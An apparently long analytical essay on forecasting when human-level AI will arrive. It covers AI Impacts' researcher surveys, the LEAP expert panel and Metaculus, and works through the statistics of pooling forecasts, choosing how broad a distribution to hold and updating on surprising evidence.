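Many of the inputs to takeoff models and scenarios come from the judgement of a few forecasters. Another approach is to ask many people for the date itself and combine their answers. AI Impacts does this with surveys of researchers, the Forecasting Research Institute with a standing panel of experts, and the website Metaculus with forecasts that anyone can submit. Their latest medians for some form of human-level AI range from 2032 to 2050, and each depends heavily on how the question is worded and how the answers are combined.

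### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

Portfolio reports that for its latest survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at any of six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The forecasts date from December 2024, and AI Impacts published them 21 months later.

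HLMI means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The question about it tells respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half give the number of years until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, which is the fixed-years framing.

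AI Impacts then fits a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with a long right tail, to each person's three points. For each year, it averages the curves' probabilities that HLMI has arrived. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) averages the curves from 1,714 answers. The published median is the date when the averaged curve crosses 50%, which can differ from the typical researcher's own 50% date.

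A gamma curve can pass exactly through only two of the three points, so it fits some respondents' answers poorly. In one example from a reanalysis of the 2023 data, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski, who did the reanalysis, then used more flexible curves that match all three points, and the average hardly changed.

The median forecast for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. AI Impacts keeps the questions almost identical, so the change between surveys is probably better evidence than any single date. But the largest change came in 2023, when AI Impacts also began inviting authors from six venues instead of two, so some of it may reflect the new respondents.

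In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the organization, discusses other possible biases. In 2023, people who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia were 84% as likely as the average researcher to respond, and they expected HLMI earlier. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Correcting for the first bias would make the median forecast earlier, and correcting for the second probably would too.

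The survey takes about 15 minutes and covers much more than dates. Only about a tenth of the 2023 respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Grace thinks people should treat the answers as rough estimates, but she argues that policymakers who ignore them will still be relying on somebody's guess.

### The same question asked in different ways

AI Impacts assigns the two framings at random, so if researchers had settled views about HLMI, both groups' answers should fit roughly the same curve. The next table shows the median 2023 answers for HLMI and for full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

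| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

Researchers asked for a date typically gave HLMI even odds within 20 years. Those asked for a probability typically gave it 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. This 20-year gap is about as large as the total change in the published median between 2016 and 2024. The published median depends partly on AI Impacts' decision to combine the two groups, and it would have been later if AI Impacts had asked everyone for probabilities.

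The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is even larger. Respondents were told in both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption, so Sarma and colleagues' explanation, economic deployment, doesn't fit the wording.

Only the HLMI question asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The full automation question also comes after several questions about particular occupations, which may remind respondents of obstacles they overlook when they think about "every task".

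Writers can cite whichever date suits their argument, and most cite the earlier one. Adamczewski checked 20 publications that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the earlier one, for HLMI. He prefers to treat the two questions as versions of the same one and pool the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The pooled median is 26 years later than the survey's usually quoted median. Because the answers depend so much on phrasing, many respondents probably have no firm date in mind before they are asked.

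### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute studies how to get accurate forecasts from people. In 2025 it started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project as a way to track what experts and the public believe about AI. The panel's early rounds also included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

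The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel's eighth round, in April and May 2026, included questions about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for when was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

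Using the panel's agreement as the test gives the question a clear answer even if people still disagree about what counts as AGI. But panelists then have to predict opinion as well as technology, and readers can easily confuse the two. For an earlier LEAP question, experts estimated what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI most closely resembled a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute initially presented as the probability of the scenario. It corrected the wording after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected.

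A panelist could answer 23% because she is certain that about a quarter of her colleagues will choose the rapid scenario. Or she could see a 20% chance that 90% of them will choose it and an 80% chance that only 6% will, which also averages to about 23%. She sees no chance of a majority choosing it in the first case and a 20% chance in the second.

Panelists may not think very long about each question either. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, calls his own entries "rushed". *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) shows that events have already overtaken some forecasts by both LEAP and AI Impacts' respondents.

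### A median with a condition attached

It is easy to read LEAP's result as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. But the median covers only the futures in which AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives those futures 80%. If one person held both views, her chance of AGI by 2050 would be:

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050 | before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

Her overall median is the date when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. If she spreads the conditional probability after 2050 evenly over the remaining 50 years, it grows by one percentage point a year, and her overall median is about 2063. If she puts most of that probability soon after 2050, her overall median is earlier. Someone who gave AGI only a 45% chance before 2100 could also have a conditional median of 2050, but her overall median would be after 2100 or not exist.

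Even 40% is only what one imaginary person would believe, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers. Suppose three panelists give AGI before 2100 a chance of 60%, 80% and 95%. Their conditional chances of arrival by 2050 are 25%, 50% and 65%, but not necessarily in that order. The two medians are always 80% and 50%, while the median of the overall chances depends on who gave which answers:

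- If the conditional chances are 50%, 25% and 65% respectively, the overall chances by 2050 are 30%, 20% and 62%. The median is 30%.
- If they are 25%, 65% and 50%, the overall chances are 15%, 52% and 48%. The median is 48%.

To get the panel's median chance of AGI by 2050, the institute would need to multiply each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

AI Impacts' HLMI date is also conditional, because respondents assume no major disruption to science. If a reader accepts a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 on that assumption, but sees a 10% chance of a disruption that would prevent it by then, their overall probability is 0.9 × 50%, or 45%.

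### Metaculus

On Metaculus, forecasters answer a question about a date by shaping a probability curve over a range of dates. They can also put probability beyond the end of the range and revise their curve whenever they like.

On 26 July 2026, its median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. The first milestone requires a single system to pass a set of tests that includes an old video game and mathematics questions from an American college entrance exam. The second requires a system that can, among other things, assemble a model car and converse for two hours without expert judges realizing it is a machine.

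The 2032 median is 18 years earlier than LEAP's conditional median, even though LEAP's definition leaves out physical work. LEAP's standard is otherwise much broader, because the AI must outperform nearly all professionals in every non-physical occupation. A system could pass Metaculus's short list of tests and still fail at many jobs.

Metaculus forecasters also differ from survey respondents. They choose which questions to answer, and those who expect AGI soon may be more inclined to forecast it. Metaculus forecasters may also follow AI more closely than the average survey respondent. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of experts and concludes that each has different weaknesses and that none of their forecasts seems especially reliable.

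Metaculus combines date forecasts by averaging the probabilities from each person's latest curve, giving newer forecasts more weight. In its published formula, the weight of the nth forecast, counting from the oldest, is proportional to e^√n, so with 1,900 forecasters, the newest 60 or so have about half the total weight. The median therefore responds quickly to news, but it mostly reflects people who forecast recently, and the total of 1,900 overstates the effective sample size.

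### How pooling sets the width

Suppose two forecasters each give a normal distribution for the year AGI arrives. One has a mean of 2030 and a standard deviation of two years, and the other has a mean of 2050 and a standard deviation of five years. Their forecasts can be combined with equal weight by averaging the probabilities they give to each date, or by averaging their dates at each percentile, so that the combined 10th percentile is halfway between their 10th percentiles.

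| Result | Averaging probabilities | Averaging quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Separate humps near 2030 and 2050 | One peak at 2040 |
| Median | Late 2035 | 2040 |
| Standard deviation | 10.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 80% interval | Early 2028 to early 2054 | Mid-2035 to mid-2044 |
| Chance before 2033 | 47% | 2% |
| Chance from the start of 2038 to the start of 2042 | 2% | 43% |

Averaging quantiles gives the most probability to dates that both forecasters consider unlikely. It also gives only a 2% chance of AGI before 2033, although one forecaster puts that chance at 93%. A government that used the resulting curve could easily decide not to prepare for an early arrival.

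Averaging probabilities keeps the disagreement. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, has two parts:

pooled variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Here that is (4 + 25)/2 + 100 = 114.5. Nearly all of this variance comes from disagreement between the forecasters, each of whom is far less uncertain than the combined forecast. Averaging quantiles leaves out the disagreement and, for normal curves, averages the two standard deviations. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the total variation in LEAP's results to experts' own uncertainty and half to disagreement among them. If half the variance comes from disagreement, ignoring it makes the standard deviation 29% smaller.

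The median of a two-humped distribution can be very unstable. In this example, it moves from 2032 to 2043 when the weight on the later forecaster rises from 45% to 55%, even though neither forecaster has changed their mind. A fairly small change in who takes part in the survey could have the same effect.

AI Impacts and Metaculus both average probabilities, though AI Impacts weights its respondents equally. LEAP's headline figures are medians of the panelists' answers, so they don't show how much the panelists disagree or how uncertain each one is.

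Adamczewski also uses medians, but builds a whole curve from them by taking the median of the respondents' probabilities at each date. Taking the median date at each probability gives the same curve. Suppose three forecasters expect AGI in 2030, 2040 and 2050, each with a standard deviation of two years. The median curve is the middle forecaster's, so its standard deviation is also two years, while averaging the probabilities gives a curve with a standard deviation of 8.4 years.

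Using the median instead of the mean affects the survey results. AI Impacts' averaged 2023 curve for high-level machine intelligence reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110, a gap of 79 years. Adamczewski's median curve has a gap of only 55 years, even though he also included the much later answers about full automation of labour. He has very little confidence that the median is an improvement and chose it mainly for convenience.

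Two other plausible ways of combining the answers fail on these data. The first is to average the years, but a few enormous answers dominate the mean. In the 2023 survey, the mean time to a 50% chance of full automation was 784,000 years, while the median was 70. The second, which some forecasters recommend, is to convert probabilities to odds and take their geometric mean, which gives extreme views more influence. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, this method gives about 1%, while the ordinary average is about 5%. It fails when respondents answer 0% or 100%, as many do, because a single 0% can force the combined probability to zero.

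Surveying more people doesn't reduce the disagreement. The 95% confidence interval that AI Impacts published around its averaged curve is narrow because the survey had thousands of respondents. It shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not how closely researchers agree. In Adamczewski's analysis, which combines tasks and occupations, the median chance of full automation by 2048 is 20%, but a quarter of the answers are below 1% and another quarter above 60%.

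## How wide the distribution should be

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that when researchers' estimates of the chance of the same event range from 1% to 60%, a forecaster should make her own distribution broad. He thinks that arguing over whether timelines are short or long pushes people to choose a side when the evidence can't yet show which is right.

Part of his case is that informed people disagree too much for any of them to dismiss the rest. When two equally good forecasters disagree, each is further from the truth about half the time, and no one person can assess all the evidence that people bring from different fields. Many of these people also have broad distributions. In 2023, Epoch AI summarized the leading estimates of when transformative AI will arrive, and every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

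Giving even a little weight to a rival forecast widens a forecaster's own distribution a lot. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 2030, with a standard deviation of two years, and her colleague expects it in 2045, with a standard deviation of five. If she gives her colleague's forecast 20% of the weight, her median moves only about eight months later, but her 90th percentile moves from mid-2032 to 2045. To keep her 90th percentile before 2035, she would have to give her colleague's forecast less than about 10% of the weight.

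Ord's own curve is for the arrival of AI that both could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he sees about a one in five chance of arrival within five years. These figures imply a hazard of about 6% a year between 2029 and 2038, and about 2% a year for the rest of the interval. The curve is consistent with both the warning that transformative AI could arrive within five years and the reply that it will probably take more than ten.

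### Which way doubt should move a forecast

Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue, which is mostly an attack on biological anchors, also deals with how a forecaster should respond to the thought that she may be wrong. An invented character called Humbali tells him that his dates are earlier than Open Philanthropy's, whose median was around 2050, so he must be more confident than they are. Any doubt about his own view should therefore move his dates later. Humbali supports this with entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

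H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

Each p is the probability of one possible year, and H is the entropy in bits. Ten equally likely years give 3.3 bits, and a hundred give 6.6. Humbali reasons that someone who puts more probability on each year before 2050 has a lower-entropy distribution, and should move toward higher entropy to the extent that they might be wrong.

Yudkowsky answers with a forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. People have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, and from that fact alone, Laplace's rule gives even odds that AGI will take more than about another 50,000 years. This distribution is very spread out, yet it gives AGI only about a 2% chance of arriving in the next thousand years. Humbali has to admit that he would consider such a claim overconfident. He then retreats to a distribution over the next century with a median 30 years away,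 which he calls the least confident view a person could realistically hold. But this is just his own forecast, and he gives no good reason for people who doubt their forecasts to adopt it.

Doubting a model should return a forecaster to whatever she would believe without it. If she gives the model a probability s of being sound, her overall chance of AGI by some date is:

P = s × P(model) + (1 − s) × P(fallback)

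The table uses s = 60% and shows the results for an optimistic and a sceptical model, each with two possible fallbacks.

| Model's chance of AGI by 2036 | Overall chance if the fallback is 5% | Overall chance if the fallback is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 72% |
| 10% | 8% | 30% |

The same amount of doubt can leave a sceptic's forecast almost unchanged or triple it, depending on the fallback forecast they would adopt if their own view were wrong. A fallback of 5% is close to what Davidson's prior gives for 2036, while someone impressed by recent progress might defend 60%. Asking the sceptic "what if you're wrong?" doesn't help them choose between the two.

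Some commenters on the dialogue objected that a probability distribution already expresses a forecaster's uncertainty, so she shouldn't widen it just because someone reminds her she could be wrong. That is right if she has allowed for mistakes in her model as well as uncertainty about its inputs. Simulations usually account only for uncertainty about the inputs, which is why Kokotajlo and Lifland adjust their model's results by hand.

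Lifland's habit of moving his median later makes sense if undiscovered mistakes usually make a model's dates too early, but corrections have moved dates in both directions. Correcting the model behind *AI 2027* moved Lifland's median more than two years later, while correcting the inputs in Davidson's extension of Cotra's model moved its median 13 years earlier. Yudkowsky also moves his dates a little later, because he has noticed that events tend to take longer than he expects.

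### Widening in both directions

A forecaster can widen a distribution without moving its median. If the distribution is a normal curve centred on the start of 2040, the chance of AGI before 2030 is 2% with a standard deviation of five years and 25% with a standard deviation of 15 years. So someone who thinks AGI is probably far off should take an early arrival more seriously if they become less sure of their view.

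The 25% exaggerates the effect, because a normal curve that wide puts 19% of its probability before 2027. A curve for the waiting time avoids this problem by treating errors as factors, so the wait is as likely to be at most half the best guess as at least double it. The next table keeps the median at the start of 2040, 13 years after the start of 2027. The typical error is a factor such that, about two thirds of the time, the true wait falls between the median wait divided by it and the median wait multiplied by it.

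| Typical error in the wait | Chance before 2030 | Chance after 2060 | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 2% | 9% | 17 years |
| Factor of 4 | 15% | 25% | 34 years |

Both tails grow, but the average wait doubles because the late tail can extend for centuries, while the early one can't start before today. This may be why widening a forecast feels like moving it later. A forecaster whose median is very close has little room to spread her probability earlier. For example, if she spreads it evenly over the ten years from 2027 and then stretches that range to a century, her median moves from 2032 to 2077.

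Even by Humbali's own measure, a less confident forecast can give an earlier date. One commenter pointed out that spreading some probability from the years around 2050 over the near future makes the biological anchors forecast earlier and less confident. Suppose a forecaster gives the five decades from 2027 chances of 5%, 20%, 45%, 20% and 10%. If she moves 15 percentage points from the third decade to the first, the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.2 bits and her median moves about two years earlier.

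### Why maximum entropy doesn't settle it

A maximum-entropy distribution, though meant to assume as little as possible, can imply near certainty that AGI won't arrive this century. Over a fixed set of years, entropy is highest when every year has the same probability. A forecaster who spreads her probability evenly over the next 10,000 years has 13.3 bits of entropy, but she gives AGI only a 0.7% chance of arriving before 2101.

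Lengthening the range always raises the entropy, so the method gives no answer until she adds another assumption. If she fixes the average wait at, say, 20 years, the maximum-entropy distribution has a constant hazard of about 5% a year. Because that hazard is fixed in advance, she would learn nothing from years without AGI, which doesn't seem humble. She also has to assume the average wait, which is much of what she wanted to find out.

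In *davidad's shortform*, davidad, a reader of the dialogue, attributes the problem to a false comparison with playing cards. Swapping the labels on the cards in a well-shuffled deck changes nothing, so every card should have the same probability. Years aren't interchangeable in this way, because reversing their order would make next year the most distant one. On this account, Humbali mistakes a neutral way of measuring lengths of time for a belief about when AGI is likely.

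The result also depends on which quantity the forecaster spreads her probability over. Suppose she is sure AGI will arrive in the 50 years from the start of 2027. She expects effective compute to grow by one order of magnitude a year for ten years and a tenth of an order of magnitude a year after that, for a total of 14 orders of magnitude. She could spread her probability evenly over dates, orders of magnitude of effective compute, or additional units of effective compute.

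| What she spreads evenly | Chance of AGI in the first ten years | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 20% | 2052 |
| Orders of magnitude of effective compute | 71% | 2034 |
| Units of effective compute | 0.01% | 2074 |

All three distributions are as even as possible on their own scale. Spreading probability evenly over units gives such a late date because 90% of the units lie in the last order of magnitude. Most people who think computing power drives AI progress would choose orders of magnitude, because AI has tended to improve with each multiplication of computing power. That reason is sensible, but it relies on knowledge about AI, so the distribution no longer comes from ignorance alone.

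### How much disagreement should count

Maximum entropy can't determine how broad a forecast should be, so Ord's case has to rest on the fact that people disagree. How much weight their opinions deserve depends on how much separate evidence they have. Humbali wants everyone to move toward the views of the people he spends time with, whom he finds credible. Yudkowsky asks why not defer to a poll of people in the street instead, and one commenter adds that counting opinions without checking where they came from counts the same evidence twice.

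This kind of double counting can badly distort a forecast. Say a forecaster gives AGI before 2032 a 25% chance, and three colleagues each report evidence for it with a Bayes factor of 3. If all three read the same study, she should move to 50%. If she treats their reports as independent, she multiplies her odds by 27 and ends up at 90%.

It doesn't follow that she should narrow her distribution when opinions share a source. Suppose everyone's errors are equally large and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. Then, on average:

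variance of the opinions = variance of the errors × (1 − ρ)

Forecasters could all be wrong in the same direction, so the range of their opinions understates the uncertainty. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, opinions with a standard deviation of 10 years imply errors with a standard deviation of about 14 years. Forecasters who relied on the AlexNet study for the speed of algorithmic progress, for example, would all have predicted dates that were too late, however closely they agreed.

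Different definitions have the opposite effect and can make people who agree appear to disagree. Suppose two people agree that AGI will arrive around 2035 and transform the economy around 2045, each with a standard deviation of three years. Asked when "advanced AI" will arrive, one gives the first forecast and the other gives the second. Averaging their two distributions gives a standard deviation of 5.8 years, nearly twice what either person believes about either event.

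Some of the disagreement Ord describes could be of this kind. In early 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. These milestones differ, but not obviously by enough to explain a gap of nearly 20 years.

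A better test is a 2023 comparison in which Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil forecast when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were still very different, so the disagreement was real. Their curves also overlapped a lot and had similar shapes, and Ord suggests that averaging the three would be reasonable. The similar shapes are weaker evidence than they seem, because Kokotajlo had worked from Cotra's spreadsheet.

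Ord defines his target rather loosely. His Forethought essay gives three example thresholds: AI that could take over if misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress. AI could reach these thresholds years apart, so his distribution may be wide partly because the event is vague. He accepts a loose threshold because he wants a date by which plans need to have had their effect.

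Ord's argument also assumes that the people who disagree are about equally good at forecasting. Yudkowsky doesn't accept that about his critics, and says he will respond to their arguments but not to their disagreement alone. He thinks people should be free to hold a narrower distribution than other people do, since they may know more. But he expects anyone who can time AGI to predict plenty of nearer events first, a demanding test that he doesn't claim to pass. He declines to name a median year and doubts that anyone will have good information about timing until about two years beforehand, if then. So he and Ord mostly disagree about deference, and nothing in the dialogue supports a narrow forecast for most people.

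### Planning with a broad distribution

A wide distribution doesn't excuse a government from acting. Ord compares a minister who settles on whichever date suits her to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, because it probably won't clear until only rushed measures are possible.

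Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for an early arrival. He worries that specialists in AI risk may focus on it too much and neglect work that takes five years or more, such as founding a research field or writing a book. On his curve, a project that takes five years to produce results has a one in five chance of coming too late, so it keeps about 80% of its value. He grants that work done now has an advantage because few people are doing it, and guesses that someone whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

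Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, commented on the essay that people can accept a broad distribution and still plan mainly for early arrival. He argues that each person's work matters more if AI arrives soon, because fewer people are working on the problem, the danger is greater and the world will still look much as it does now. He also thinks that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. He expects AI sooner than Ord does, giving a 25% chance that it fully automates AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

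A simple calculation shows what they disagree about. Let p be the chance that AI arrives within five years. A long-term project is worth 1 if AI arrives later than that and nothing if it arrives sooner. A short-term project is worth L if AI arrives within five years and keeps a share r of that value if it doesn't. The short-term project is the better choice if:

L × [p + r(1 − p)] > 1 − p

| Chance of arrival within five years | L needed if r = 0 | L needed if r = 1/2 |
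|---|---|---|
| 20%, as on Ord's curve | more than 4 | more than 1.3 |
| 50%, as Greenblatt estimates for automated AI research | more than 1 | more than 0.7 |

Ord's curve gives a 20% chance that AI comes early. Suppose short-term work keeps half its value if AI comes late. Even someone who accepts Ord's curve should then choose it whenever it is worth at least a third more if AI comes early than long-term work is if AI comes late. If short-term work keeps none of its value, it has to be worth more than four times as much. The choice depends at least as much on r, the fraction of value kept, as on the forecast. r can even be negative, because, as Ord warns, people who stake their reputation on an early date may find nobody listening when AI does arrive. With r at −0.1, short-term work would have to be worth nearly seven times as much.

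## What a surprising observation does to concentrated and diffuse priors

The width of a forecaster's distribution affects how she responds to news as well as how she plans. Two people with the same median can see the same result and end up with very different forecasts, and the one who was more surprised may change her forecast less.

### Surprise and change of mind

Surprisal measures how unexpected an outcome was, given the probability p that the forecaster had put on it:

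surprisal = log₂(1/p)

Surprisal is measured in bits. An outcome with a 50% chance has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with a 12.5% chance has 3 bits, and one with a 1% chance has about 6.6 bits.

A very surprising outcome needn't change a forecast. Suppose a new model could get any of 10,000 scores on a test, and a forecaster considers them all equally likely. Any score then has a surprisal of about 13 bits. But if the score she sees was just as likely with AGI near as with AGI far away, it shouldn't change her forecast for AGI.

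An unsurprising outcome can also settle a question. Suppose she gives even odds to two theories, one implying that the model is certain to pass a test and the other that it is certain to fail. A pass has a surprisal of only 1 bit, but it raises her credence in the first theory from 50% to 100%.

Bayes' rule links the two ideas. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

log₂[P(H | E) / P(H)] = (surprisal of E on her whole view) − (surprisal of E if H is true)

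Her predictive distribution is the average of her hypotheses' predictions, weighted by the probability she gives each hypothesis. A hypothesis gains probability when the evidence is less surprising under that hypothesis than under her predictive distribution.

### One result and two priors

Suppose two forecasters expect AI to improve at the same pace. Let θ be the natural logarithm of the true pace divided by the expected one, so that 0 means progress is as expected and 1 means it is 2.7 times as fast. Both forecasters have a normal prior centred on 0. The concentrated prior has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the forecaster who holds it thinks the pace is probably within about 20% of her best guess. The diffuse prior has a standard deviation of 1, which allows for an error of a factor of 2.7 in either direction.

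They then see a measurement of θ with a normal error whose standard deviation is 0.3. It comes out at 1. With prior standard deviation τ, error σ and result y, the new estimate is:

estimate = y × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

For the concentrated forecaster this is 0.04/0.13 = 0.31, and for the diffuse forecaster it is 1/1.09 = 0.92.

| | Concentrated prior | Diffuse prior |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation before the result | 0.20 | 1.00 |
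| Chance given to a result of 1 or more | 0.28% | 17% |
| Surprisal of a result that high | 8.5 bits | 2.6 bits |
| New estimate of θ | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| New estimate of the pace | 1.4 times as expected | 2.5 times as expected |
| Standard deviation after the result | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The concentrated forecaster was far more surprised, but her estimate moved only a third as far. She is also a little more confident than before, even though her forecast was badly wrong, because in this model the standard deviation shrinks by the same amount whatever the result. She would need 25 such measurements, averaging 1, to reach the estimate that the diffuse forecaster reached after one.

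The concentrated forecaster moved by 1.5 of her own standard deviations and the diffuse forecaster by only 0.9 of hers, but the diffuse forecaster's distribution also became much narrower. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the total change, averages log₂(posterior/prior) over the posterior. By coincidence, it is about 1.75 bits for both forecasters.

An onlooker may care more about which forecaster to trust. Each predictive distribution is normal with variance τ² + σ². Its density at the observed value of 1 is 0.024 for the concentrated forecaster and 0.242 for the diffuse one, so the result was 10 times as likely on the diffuse view. An onlooker who had trusted them equally should now give the diffuse forecaster 91% of the weight.

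A measurement of 0.1 would have favoured the concentrated forecaster by a factor of 2.8. Any result within 0.56 of zero favours her, but never by a factor of more than 2.9, while a result far from zero can favour the diffuse forecaster by any amount. So a concentrated view gains credit in small, frequent steps if it is right, but can lose that credit after a single result if it is wrong. The small gains can also mislead, because 41% of results will favour the concentrated view even if the diffuse one is right.

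### Tails decide who gives way

The concentrated forecaster's estimate of 0.31 is an odd compromise, 1.5 standard deviations from the centre of her prior and 2.3 measurement errors from the result. If the result had been 2, she would have estimated a pace of 0.62, which neither her prior nor the result supports, since it is about 3 standard deviations from the centre of the prior and more than 4 measurement errors from the result.

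O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review fifty years of work on such conflicts. With normal models, the posterior typically falls between the two conflicting sources. With heavy-tailed distributions, whose probability falls off much more slowly far from the centre, the posterior usually stays close to one source, and the other has less influence as the conflict grows. The statistician Philip Dawid set out conditions for this in 1973. Roughly, the source with the heavier tail loses influence.

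The next table shows this for three priors: the concentrated normal prior, a Cauchy distribution (a standard heavy-tailed curve) whose middle half covers the same range, and a mixture that gives 90% weight to the concentrated normal prior and 10% to the diffuse one. The measurement error is still normal.

| Result | Estimate, normal prior | Estimate, Cauchy prior | Estimate, 90/10 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
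| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.90 | 1.83 |

After an ordinary result, all three forecasters reach almost the same conclusion. They differ only when the result is extreme, because the normal prior assigns a probability of about one in 3.5 million to a pace at least 2.7 times as fast as expected, while the Cauchy prior assigns it 4%. A forecaster with the normal prior therefore finds a very large measurement error more likely than an extremely fast pace, but one with the Cauchy prior finds the fast pace more likely.

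Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi found the same issue in clinical trials, where doctors want to use earlier data without letting it override the new trial. They point out that people often have good information about the centre and width of a prior but hardly any about its tails, which are what matter when the prior conflicts with new data. They call the usual light-tailed priors "dogmatic". The word also seems to fit a forecaster who has good reasons to expect a certain pace but chooses a normal curve for convenience, and so commits herself to odds of one in 3.5 million.

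A heavy-tailed measurement error has the opposite effect. Suppose the concentrated forecaster knows that tests occasionally go badly wrong, perhaps because the answers leaked into a model's training data. She keeps her normal prior but gives the error a Cauchy distribution whose middle half covers the same range as before. A result of 1 now moves her estimate to only 0.09, and a result of 2 moves it to 0.04. The more surprising result moves her less because she concludes that the test was faulty. This can be sensible, but she will never learn from surprising results if she suspects the test every time.

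These results come from simple models. Gagnon (2021) studies how well heavy-tailed priors resolve conflicts in regression, but O'Hagan and Pericchi warn that the theory is far from covering the complex models people routinely use. The simulations used to forecast AI timelines have many interacting inputs, so giving one of them a heavy tail doesn't guarantee that the whole forecast will respond sensibly to a surprising observation.

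### Why a prior can be too vague

Diffuse priors adapt well to surprising evidence, but a forecaster who made hers as wide as possible would hardly change her estimate and would ruin her case against the concentrated forecaster. In the table, the result stays at 1 while the diffuse prior gets wider.

| Standard deviation of the diffuse prior | Its estimate | Bayes factor against the concentrated prior |
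|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 10 in its favour |
| 3 | 0.99 | 5 in its favour |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.7 in its favour |
| 100 | 1.00 | 6 against it |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 59 against it |

A standard deviation of 10 implies about a one in three chance that the pace is more than 22,000 times faster or slower than expected. Almost all the probability goes to values that don't occur, so little is left for those that might. The original standard deviation of 1 is very close to the best possible width for a result of 1, but forecasters have to choose the width before they see the result.

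This is a version of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, which Harold Jeffreys mentioned in 1939 and Dennis Lindley made famous in 1957. In its usual form, one hypothesis is that a quantity is exactly zero, and the other spreads probability over a range of values. According to *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022), if the sample grows while the p-value (the chance of data at least this extreme if the quantity is zero) stays the same, the Bayes factor increasingly favours zero, whatever the prior on the alternative.

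For example, a result that just reaches the conventional 5% level of significance can favour zero, though many researchers would report it as evidence against zero. If the alternative is a normal prior with the same standard deviation as the error in a single observation, the Bayes factor favours zero by a factor of 1.5 with 100 observations, 15 with 10,000, and 147 with a million. In a sample of a million, the measured effect in a borderline result is tiny, and the alternative put almost all its probability on larger effects.

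*On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2015) explains that, in the extreme case, an alternative hypothesis whose prior has infinite variance loses regardless of the data. A forecaster who expresses complete ignorance with an infinitely wide prior therefore can't expect evidence to support her hypothesis.

The paradox can apply to AI forecasts even though few people believe that AI will progress at exactly one pace. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) notes that an exact value is often a useful stand-in for a prior sufficiently concentrated around it. Evidence will therefore usually favor a person with a narrow forecast over someone who says only that "anything could happen," even when the narrow forecast is rather poor.

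### Checking a prior against the result

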